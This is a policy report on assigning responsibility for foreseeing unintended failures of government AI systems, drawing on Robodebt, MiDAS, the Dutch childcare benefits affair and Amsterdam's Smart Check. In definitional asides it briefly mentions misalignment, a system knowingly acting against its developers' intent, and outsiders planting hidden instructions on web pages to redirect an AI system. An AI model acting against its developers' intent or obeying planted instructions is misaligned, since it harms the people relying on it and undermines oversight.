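# Who should be responsible for foreseeing unintended failures of new AI systems in government

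## Unintended failures and the duty to look for them

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect fraud, plan inspections, deliver services and help officials decide cases. Some of these systems fail in ways that neither their builders nor their users intended. An agency can wait for these failures to emerge, or it can assign someone to look for them first. The *duty to anticipate* is the assigned task of looking for unintended failures before an agency uses a system, and of acting on what is found. The *owner* of a system is the named person who holds this duty for it. There are several candidates for owner, because the company that sells the system, the official whose programme uses it and the specialists who oversee AI across the agency each know things that the others don't.

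Imagine a benefits agency that handles 1,000,000 claims a year, of which 20,000 are wrong. It buys a model from an outside company, the *supplier*, to flag claims for fraud review. The model flags 80% of the wrong claims and 3% of the correct ones, and a caseworker reviews each flagged claim. The agency withholds payment on any claim under review, following a rule it wrote long before anyone thought of buying a model.

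### What counts as unintended

An *unintended failure* is harmful or wrong behaviour that neither the system's builder nor its user intended. The agency's model would fail in this way if it flagged many honest seasonal workers, whose earnings vary from month to month, when nobody at the supplier or the agency wanted that. By contrast, a fraud ring that worked out which answers keep a claim's score low and coached its members to give them would be attacking the system, and a manager who ran a neighbour's claim through the model out of spite would be misusing it. If a minister ordered the agency to flag seasonal workers to drive them off benefits, that would be bad policy rather than an unintended failure, because the model would be doing what the minister wanted and no test of it would show that the order was a mistake.

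Other writers make similar distinctions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates malicious use from malfunctions and puts broad social effects, such as those on jobs, in a separate category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents from misuse and from misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developers' intent. Misalignment would still be an unintended failure under the definition above, since neither builder nor user intended it.

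*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, classes a risk as unintentional when it comes from an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. By that definition, if a supplier's tests show that a system wrongly flags 3% of correct claims, the failure stops being unintentional once the agency has read the results. It seems better to judge whether a failure is unintentional by what people meant to happen. Somebody already expects many of the failures worth looking for, and a duty that covered only unexpected ones would excuse the owner from responsibility for the failures that are easiest to prevent.

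*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) considers only the operator's intent, so it counts a failure as unintentional even when an outsider plants hidden instructions on a web page to redirect a well-meaning operator's system. This report treats that as an attack, because the outsider intended it. The definition here does include innocent user errors, such as a caseworker taking a high score as proof of fraud. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) also includes people who unknowingly use a system outside its intended scope.

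Engineers define failure more narrowly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses a definition from an international standard, under which a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function within specified limits. This works well when someone has specified the right limits. In the case of the seasonal workers, the model stays within its 3% limit, and the payment system withholds money on claims under review, as the old rule requires. Together, they cause honest people to miss their rent. This is an *emergent failure*, an unintended failure that arises from a combination of parts that each work as specified. Checking the parts one by one will not find it.

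The public record of AI incidents is mostly about things other than unintended failures. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. Malicious actors and misuse account for 43% of them, and failures of system safety for only 13%. The 13% figure surely understates unintended failures, because discrimination and false information, which are also often unintended, are counted separately. The databases also depend on media coverage, and a deepfake scam is more likely to be reported than a few hundred late benefit payments.

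### Why learning systems fail differently

Ordinary software follows rules that people wrote, and even a small mistake in those rules can be ruinous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which crashed because of a single missing hyphen. But a careful reader could have noticed that mistake in the text.

A *learning system* is one whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by people. The supplier adjusts the model until its scores for past claims fit what investigators found. If investigators used to look hardest at people with irregular earnings, they will have found more errors among them, and the finished model will score irregular earnings as suspicious. The model contains no written rule about seasonal workers that anyone could read. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) calls such systems under-specified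 because they reach a goal without explicit instructions, which leaves more uncertainty about what they will do. MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021) points out that even the designers may not know which factors drive a decision. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, lists the difficulty of knowing what to test among the ways AI differs from ordinary software.

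Conditions also change after launch. NIST warns that training data can become outdated or no longer fit the setting it was collected in. Suppose the supplier trained the model on claims from years of low unemployment. Then a recession brings in thousands of first-time claimants, who fill in the form badly. The model has not changed, but its scores now mean something different. Written rules go out of date too, but an official can read an old rule and see that it no longer fits.

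Sometimes the model itself changes, and Allmendinger and colleagues note that providers can alter AI systems without notifying the organisations that deploy them. An agency that tested its model in January may be running a different one in June, to which the January results may not apply. For this reason, the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which is guidance for departments, tells teams that there is no "final version" to validate against and that they must keep assessing risk until they retire the system.

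### How much an owner can find

The same toolkit advises teams to study past incidents, run stress tests and watch trial versions in real conditions. Each method reveals a different kind of failure, which affects what an agency can fairly ask of an owner.

When failures are already known from similar systems, the agency can ask a great deal of the system's owner. The owner should search the incident databases and catalogues, call other agencies that use similar models, and record whether each known failure could happen in this system. Not having heard of a failure is a poor excuse when it is on a public list. Still, the lists have gaps. Risks from several AI systems interacting appear in only 7% of the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed. Organisations also keep failures quiet. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file with the US securities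 regulator, and the companies disclosed fewer than 2% of them in their own filings. How much an owner can learn from other organisations' failures depends on whether those organisations publish them, which is a good reason for the UK Government's request that departments log their AI risks centrally and share the log.

Other failures can be found before launch with effort. Slattery and colleagues list unequal performance across groups as a standard risk, so any owner should know that a fraud model can treat some claimants worse than others. The owner would still have to find out that this model does so to seasonal workers, and that the old payment rule then stops their money. This need not be difficult. The owner could run the model over last year's claims, compare how often it flags seasonal and year-round workers, and then follow one flagged claim through to payment.

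The UK Government tells teams to identify as many scenarios as possible, however unlikely. That is sensible advice for a workshop, but an owner should not be judged against it afterwards, because there is always one more scenario. Porter and colleagues offer better tests for whether somebody has been given a role fairly. The role should be clear and suited to its context, and the effort it takes should be in proportion to the need. The person should be able to carry it out with the support available, and it should not clash with their other duties, as it would for an engineer ordered to deliver on time when the product may not be safe. For an agency that buys its model, the support available includes access to the model. Bengio and colleagues report that bugs often escape testers, particularly those with limited access or resources, and that finding no risk does not mean the risk is low.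 An owner should therefore record what the search covered and what the supplier refused access to, since finding no problems in a shallow search is weak evidence that the system is safe.

People can discover other failures only once the system is in use. Two years after launch, for example, a delivery company might start paying its riders every evening through an app, and their claims would look like nothing in the training data. It would be unfair to expect the owner to have named that failure in advance, since nobody could have, but the agency can ask the owner to assume that something of the kind will happen. Government Communications says in *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) that any intervention with new technology contains "unknown unknowns". MITRE advises planning for failure and working out beforehand how to recover from it, with paper backups if necessary. For the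 benefits agency, this means monitoring how often the model flags different kinds of claimant, making sure complaints reach the owner, keeping the old manual procedure in working order, and having somebody available with the authority to switch the model off.

Failures move between these groups. Once one agency finds out about the delivery riders and publishes its finding, every other owner of a similar model can fairly be expected to know about it.

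### Four meanings of "responsible"

When the seasonal workers' money stops, people will ask who was responsible. They could mean several things by it.

They might be asking whose task it was to look for the failure. Porter and colleagues, building on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, call this role-responsibility. It is forward-looking, and a person can have it for years without anything going wrong.

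People who ask who is responsible for a failure might also mean who must explain to a parliament, a court or an auditor what the agency did and why. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats accountability as this kind of relation between actors and the forums that check them. Having to explain a failure does not imply wrongdoing, since an owner who searched well and still missed it must explain it too.

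*Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) gives five conditions for blame: moral agency, causality, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. With learning systems, the main difficulty is the knowledge condition. Porter and colleagues ask whether the person could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, which depends partly on how discoverable the failure was. An owner who missed a failure that was on every public list is much easier to blame than one who missed the failure involving the delivery riders.

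Legal liability does not always match blame. In a common-law negligence case, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Strict liability requires no proof of fault. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* defends it for harms with many contributors because the victims would otherwise bear the losses from bad luck.

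Who should foresee unintended failures is mainly a question about the first two meanings of responsibility, having the task and having to answer for it. An agency can settle both before launch by naming a person, while blame and liability depend on events that have not happened yet. Confusing the meanings also does harm. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that tells investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because people hear it as blame. The model can have a task but no moral or legal duties, so "the algorithm did it" does not answer the question in any relevant sense.

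### Seven people and one failure

Besides the supplier, six people or teams in and around the benefits agency are involved with the model. The *programme official* is accountable for the results of the benefits programme. The *chief AI officer* is the senior official who oversees AI across the agency. Any of the six could have found the problem with the seasonal workers before launch, but each has a reason to assume that someone else is dealing with it.

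| Who | Job | Why someone else must be looking |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Builds the model and tests its accuracy | The agency knows what it does with a flag; the supplier has never heard of the payment rule |
| Data team | Feeds claims into the model | The supplier tested the model, so the team need only check that the data arrive complete |
| Programme official | Runs the benefits programme | The chief AI officer has experts for this |
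| Chief AI officer | Oversees every AI system in the agency | The programme official knows the claimants |
| Caseworker | Reviews flagged claims, one at a time | The agency would not supply a tool that nobody had checked |
| Auditor | Examines the programme after the fact | Looking ahead is management's job |
| Minister | Answers to parliament | Officials would have raised any problem |

None of these people is lazy, and most of what they believe about their colleagues is reasonable, but the seasonal workers still lose their money. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, a phrase that *Governing AI Agents* (2025) traces to Dennis Thompson's work on the moral responsibility of public officials. The problem usually comes up after a disaster, when so many people have contributed that no single one seems to be at fault. In the benefits agency it arises earlier, when somebody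 should be looking for failures and nobody is.

Some evidence suggests that real organisations work like this. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) describes engineers who may expect business managers, liability officers or social responsibility staff to assess a system's wider effects, while the ethicists hired to do so may have only an advisory role with no real say. Government Communications imagine a manager who uses an AI tool to sift job applications and accepts its scores because she assumes her organisation would not encourage the use of an unreliable tool. Because the example is fictional, it shows only how natural her assumption is.

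Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies that had provided the AI system in an incident had already warned of that kind of harm in their filings 58% of the time, compared with 24% for companies that had only deployed somebody else's system. This evidence is indirect, because companies write these filings for investors and may leave out a risk they looked into and thought too small to mention. But the gap is consistent with buyers leaving it to sellers to look for risks.

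Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that a government cannot shift public responsibility onto its vendors, and that it should map the roles of everyone involved, from developers to auditors. Such a map would help the benefits agency but would not by itself solve its problem, because all seven already have clear jobs and none of those jobs includes finding out whom the model might hurt by accident.

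## Past failures and who could have foreseen them

In the benefits agency, nobody looks for the failure. In most of the best-documented real cases, someone in or close to government saw the problem early, sometimes before launch, but the system still ran for months or years. If this is common, assigning an official to look for failures will achieve little unless other officials have to respond to what that official finds.

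Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in Michigan and the Dutch childcare benefits affair all became scandals. The fourth case here, Amsterdam's Smart Check, was a serious attempt to avoid one. Robodebt and MiDAS followed fixed rules, while Smart Check and the Dutch tax office's risk model learned from data.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme that the Australian government ran from about 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Software compared the income people had reported while on benefits with the tax office's figures. Where the two differed, it spread the tax office's total evenly over the period and used that average to calculate the benefits the person was due. The government then issued a debt notice for any benefits paid above that amount and used outside debt collectors to pursue the debt.

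Averaging gives wrong results for anyone whose income is uneven. For example, a fruit picker might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then have no work and claim benefits from January to June. Spread over the 26 fortnights of the year, the earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight. The picker truthfully reported earning nothing in the 13 fortnights on benefits, but averaging makes it look as if they failed to declare A$13,000. Anyone could have found this problem before launch by working through a simple example like this one.

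The New Daily (2023) put the money wrongly recovered at more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each.

The earliest known warning came before the scheme began. According to the Australian legal magazine LSJ, the Department of Human Services set out the main features in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle. In October it told the Department of Social Services about the scheme. Social Services took its own legal advice and learned in November that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission into the scheme found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. The head of either department could have raised the alarm, and ministers could have stopped the scheme. Officials sent papers to the Human Services Minister, Marise Payne, in January 2015.

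More warnings followed once the notices went out. Members of the tribunal that reviews benefit decisions rejected averaging in many cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Several oversight bodies also held inquiries. The scheme continued until 2019, when the Federal Court ruled it unlawful. The next year, the government reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

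It is debatable whether all of this was an unintended failure. Officials wanted savings, and nobody seems to have wanted false debts. But Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, in a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). If an official keeps using a method they know is unlawful, the resulting failure is not entirely accidental.

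### MiDAS

Michigan had already used a similar calculation. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud. The system spread a claimant's quarterly income evenly across every week in the quarter, as a federal court explained in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*.

In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a later ruling in the same lawsuit, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed fixed sequences of conditions, which the agency called logic trees. The agency wrote them, and a software company, FAST Enterprises, turned them into code. When wage records and a claim disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper, and the system treated a failure to reply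 as deliberate fraud. It also found deliberate fraud whenever a claimant ticked certain boxes, even if she had stated that she did not intentionally give false information. MiDAS then issued a demand for repayment, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, MiDAS intercepted her tax refund, and the agency could take part of her wages.

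Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and she says she never saw it. A year later it billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380. According to Government Technology, MiDAS ruled on claims going back as far as 2007. People seldom check an account they stopped using years ago. Agencies ordinarily send questionnaires and set deadlines, but here the combination led to fraud findings against people who had no reason to keep checking their accounts.

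The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015, which concerned 49,910 people. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), published by the agency, covers 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. The computer had decided 40,195 of them by itself, and reviewers reversed 85% of those findings. An investigator had also worked on the other 22,589, and reviewers reversed 44% of these. In all, they reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. Most of the people concerned had received money they weren't entitled to, but the system was wrong about their intent, which it had no means of judging.

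The 44% figure is a reason not to rely on human review. Staff used the same logic trees as the computer, and a person who has to apply a bad rule will mostly repeat its mistakes. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, though, because the investigators may have received harder cases.

Two warnings seem to have come from people close to the project. A consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, recommended that the software only propose a decision for an examiner to review, and that the form make clear that answering was mandatory. The agency did neither. CSG was not a consistent critic, though, since it also recommended spreading income and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

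The other warning came from Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency and later led its policy unit. He testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". Geskey was a defendant, and this account favored him. In a later opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the same court found it unclear whether he had given the advice to Sharon Moffet-Massey, director from April 2014, or to her predecessor.

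Moffet-Massey had the power to act. She approved forms, processes and changes to the system and received updates every week or two, but said she had known of no "issues". The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to the state auditor's figures in FOX 17 (2016), though some of these had nothing to do with fraud. Around August 2015, staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic decisions, which had run for 22 months, switched off. The next month, the US Department of Labor wrote to her that an automated system is not allowed to decide that someone committed fraud.

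The courts did not hold her liable for the delay. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Sutton (2023) ruled for Moffet-Massey and Geskey because the remaining claimants hadn't shown a breach of clearly established law. By then the case covered only claims in which the state had offered several procedural protections before taking benefits away.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. It used a risk model, trained on past applications, to select applications for closer review. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, the office also used applicants' second nationality for automatic classification in its risk system. Fraud teams opened other cases without the model. Once officials suspected fraud, they could stop the allowance and demand repayment of what parents had already received.

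An older rule made those demands ruinous. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court held that parents who had failed to pay part of their own contribution lost the whole year's allowance, so a small shortfall could leave them having to repay all of it. This resembles the benefits agency, where a flag causes harm through a payment rule that nobody thought to examine. Testing the risk model would have shown which parents it singled out, but not what happened to them afterwards.

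Over six years, Dutch officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

The tax office could have prevented some of the discrimination years earlier. It should have deleted its records of second nationality in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the Dutch privacy regulator called this "unlawful, discriminatory, and therefore improper". An official could have found the problem quickly by comparing a list of the data fields with the law.

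The best-known warning is the Palmen memo, which a specialist coordinator at the tax office wrote in March 2017 about CAF 11 Hawaï, the fraud investigation from which the wider scandal grew. The coordinator advised compensating the parents, but the office didn't follow the advice, according to a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Parliament received the memo only in November 2020. The finance ministry then had the accountants PwC trace everyone who had seen it, and PwC published its findings in *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021). The benefits office had both the warning and the power to act on it. In an internal comment from March 2020 that PwC found, an official noted that the benefits office had rejected the 2017 proposal to stop the case.

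In the Ministerie van Financiën's letter to parliament, *Parlementaire ondervraging kinderopvangtoeslag* (2022), the responsible state secretary agreed that quicker action on the memo could have prevented much misery. But March 2017 was already late, because many parents had been in trouble for years by then.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Officials in Amsterdam knew about these scandals and set out to do better. Normally a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them.

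The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56 for investigation. An investigator first checked whether the flag made sense, and an official outside the investigation made the final decision. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model that lets people trace each score to the characteristics behind it.

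They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who tested the model with the city's help, saw two weaknesses in this data. Past investigators may have suspected some groups more readily than others, and the city admitted that the investigators' labels were partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were also labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the people they screened.

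The city then had to decide what would count as a fair model. Lighthouse Reports used results from the first version of the model to compare Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the group that it flags wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
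| Share wrongly flagged among people it flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants merited investigation, according to the people who labelled the cases. When two groups differ in this way, a model that makes mistakes cannot produce equal results for both on every measure. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

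Next, the team ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team also examined the caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

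To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among cases that hadn't, it did the reverse. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the correction made the model less fair to full-time parents, who had already fared worse than other applicants. The city's bias analysis missed this because nobody had looked at whether applicants had children.

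The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all reviewed and approved the project before launch. The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city, met the team in late 2021 and persuaded it to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022, its members called for an end to the experiment. They wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everybody was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that reweighting by nationality could still leave groups such as migrant women worse off, and that such effects would be hard to detect. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

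The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the bias had reappeared in reverse. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that merited investigation. The training data probably explain the extra flags. Half the cases the model learned from were suspect, so it needed a higher threshold for flagging real applications, of which far fewer are suspect. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has a comparably simple explanation for the reversed bias.

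Some of the gap may have been due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 women against 80 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in roughly one pilot in six. If the share of wrong flags was higher, chance would be a weaker explanation. In its summary on Openresearch.amsterdam, the city calls the bias analysis inconclusive and says the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which contradicts the journalists. The two sides may have used different comparisons. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which left nothing to compare it with, while the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications.

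The team wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. Its manager, Paul de Koning, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with enormous bias.

On a favourable view, this is how foresight should work. The city tested in stages, looked for harm to particular groups, and stopped after about 1,600 applications, whereas Michigan continued until it had made tens of thousands of fraud findings. The city also gave outsiders enough access to check its work. It estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

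Critics of the project don't accept that account. The people the system would assess had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier, and real applicants faced needless investigations in the meantime. Councillor Elisabeth IJmker asked what else the money could have bought. But cancelling the model didn't ensure that applicants were treated fairly. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own tests had found to be biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

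The public record is also out of date. In its entry for Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register (*Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025), the city marks the model as out of use but still says that it judges applications better than staff can and treats almost all groups more equally.

### Missed warnings and ignored ones

A failure is *missed* if nobody describes it until it does harm. A warning is *ignored* if someone with the power to act receives it and carries on without a good answer to it. Agencies need different remedies for these, because better searching helps with missed failures but not with warnings an agency already has.

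The Palmen memo is a clear example of an ignored warning. CSG's advice to have an examiner review each decision is another, since the agency commissioned the advice and then built a system that did the opposite. Geskey's advice is probably a third, if he gave it when and how he said he did. The Australian legal advice is harder to classify. In November 2014 one department held it while the other, Human Services, designed the scheme, and an official there who had never seen the advice can't be said to have ignored it. But that excuse no longer held once the tribunal decisions had accumulated.

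*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) describes a "governance vacuum" in which an AI incident falls outside every unit's mandate. The paper is mainly about cybersecurity, and the idea fits the invented benefits agency better than it fits these scandals. In Michigan, a director approved every form, and the Dutch benefits office could have stopped a case that its own specialist told it to stop.

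Amsterdam is the best example of a missed failure. The Participation Council had said the system might discriminate, and de Zwart had said reweighting might hide unfairness to smaller groups. Neither seems to have predicted that the bias would reverse and work against women and Dutch nationals. Nobody looked for the effect on parents, though a standard check would have found it.

The biggest surprise came from a learning system, which may not be a coincidence. Officials could read the rules behind Robodebt and MiDAS, and lawyers or consultants who read them objected. Amsterdam's team could also read its model, but the pilot still surprised them. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they give some reason to expect different things from owners of different systems. It is fair to blame an owner for not reading a rule, but the owner of a learning system is better judged by whether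 they arranged to discover surprises while the system affected few people.

### What a named owner would have changed

A named owner would probably have made the most difference in Michigan. Before launch, the owner could have tested the logic trees on old cases that examiners had already decided. Twenty cases would have been enough to reveal the problem, since 85% of the computer's findings were later reversed. The owner would also have needed to care about the difference between a mistake and a lie, at an agency whose consultants regarded reluctance to find fraud as a problem to fix. A manager judged by the amount of fraud found might have seen the same results as a success.

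In Australia, an owner would have had to put in writing whether averaging was accurate and lawful. Asking the other department in late 2014 would have settled whether it was lawful. But an owner who answered to the people pressing for savings might have chosen not to ask, and the collusion that Holmes described makes that quite plausible. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, many of which deal with getting bad news to the right people. It recommended that legal advice accompany new policy proposals to cabinet, and that a system be set up to bring significant tribunal decisions to senior officials. It also recommended that departments either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they left it in draft.

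In 2017 the Dutch coordinator was already doing part of an owner's job without the title. The title would have changed little without the power to suspend the recoveries, or at least the right to a written answer from someone who had that power. An owner appointed by 2014 could have had the nationality records deleted on time. The all-or-nothing rule would have been harder to challenge, because until October 2019 the tax office could reply that the highest court agreed.

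Amsterdam had most of what an owner provides. De Koning managed the pilot against criteria that the city had set beforehand, and Groot Wassink could stop it and did. An owner might also have added a check on parents, raised the threshold before the city used the model on real applicants, and had caseworkers screen the same applications for comparison. These steps would have made the pilot more informative, but they wouldn't have settled the Participation Council's objection that the city shouldn't score welfare applicants this way at all. Elected politicians have to answer that objection, although an owner can report it.

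### Failures that leave no report

These cases came to light because something went badly wrong or, in Amsterdam, because the city was unusually open. Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material in other investigations. When an official reads a proposal, notices that averaging would be unfair to seasonal workers and has it dropped, there is no inquiry and usually no public record. We therefore can't tell from these cases how often foresight works, and they probably make government look worse at it than it is.

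Past failures may also make warnings look more reliable than they are. Inquiries into failed projects nearly always find somebody who objected, but nobody searches the files of projects that went well. De Koning thought that the Participation Council would never have backed Smart Check in any form. If so, the council's opposition was weak evidence about that particular model, even though the result seemed to prove the council right. Officials can do more with a specific warning, such as the Australian advice that one method broke one law, because they can check it.

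Official findings also take a long time. The Royal Commission reported nine years after Human Services first set out the scheme. The first evidence about newer systems therefore often comes from journalists. In May 2026, for instance, Lighthouse Reports' *Methodologies Archive* added an account of an investigation into an AI system that determines what people in Kenya pay for healthcare. Journalists can test such a system and interview the people it affects, but unlike a royal commission, they can't compel officials to hand over the memos that would show who knew about a problem and when.

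## Choosing who should hold the duty

In Michigan or Australia, an owner with the wrong incentives might have changed nothing, so it matters a great deal who gets the job.

Five tests help to compare the candidates. *Knowledge* means that the candidate knows how the system works and how the agency uses it, or could easily find out. *Control* means being able to change the model or the procedures around it. A candidate has a *reason to look hard* if they lose something by missing a failure. *Authority* is the power to delay the launch or stop the system without asking permission. *Distance* means the candidate could accept a delay without losing money, reputation or a promotion.

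One person can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others. The programme official will have to answer for a failure and so has a reason to look for possible failures in advance. But finding one could delay the launch, which would also make the official look bad.

### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson prefers to address the problem of many hands by asking what each person did. He rejects the two usual responses, which put all the responsibility either on whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or on everyone collectively, because he thinks both distort the idea of responsibility.

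Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that people are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped to cause it, and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. The common plea that someone else would have done the same thing does not excuse an official, because it would excuse each of the others in turn and leave nobody responsible. Ignorance is no excuse if it is deliberate or negligent. An oil executive can be responsible without having foreseen that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure, because pressure to finish quickly makes such shortcuts probable. Similarly, the programme official could fairly be expected to know that a fraud model may treat some honest group badly, even without knowing that the group would be seasonal workers.

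Thompson accepts that this has limits, because the individuals' combined faults are often much smaller than the harm. He therefore wants organisations to name overseers in advance, who must look for defects in how the organisation works and answer for it if they don't. This means "creating more hands", but with more precise responsibilities. The owner of one fraud model has a smaller job than these overseers, who look after the structure of a whole organisation, and probably an easier one, since there is a definite thing to examine.

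The US commission on the attacks of September 2001 is an example of what happens when an inquiry doesn't name who was responsible. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) recounts that the commission's members decided not to blame individuals, and that the most prominent of the four failures they listed was a "failure of imagination". That finding presumably applied to everyone, so it was little help in working out which office to change.

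Thompson also wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, and admits that these conflict. People learn how an organisation really works by spending years inside it and making friends who tell them things, and those friendships make them less independent. For the same reason, no candidate in the benefits agency is likely to do well on both.

### Responsibility for the unforeseeable

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be responsible for what a learning system does. The best-known argument is from 2004, by Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*:

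1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual describes what the machine does, so the operator answers for the consequences when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
3. A learning machine gets its behaviour from data and experience, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict exactly what it will do.
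4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for its mistakes, and society is unwilling to give up such machines.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great expense. Two decades later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that there was still no accepted solution.

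Even if he is right about blame for a particular mistake, somebody can still have the task of looking for mistakes, and two of his footnotes support this. In one, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. In the other, he concedes that the behaviour of these machines is statistically predictable. Such statistics are useful to someone deciding whether to launch a system, although he dismisses them because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee anything about a particular lift. Nobody can predict which correct claims the fraud model will flag next year, but its owner can work out that there will be about 29,400 of them (3% of 980,000) and use past claims to estimate which groups they will come from.

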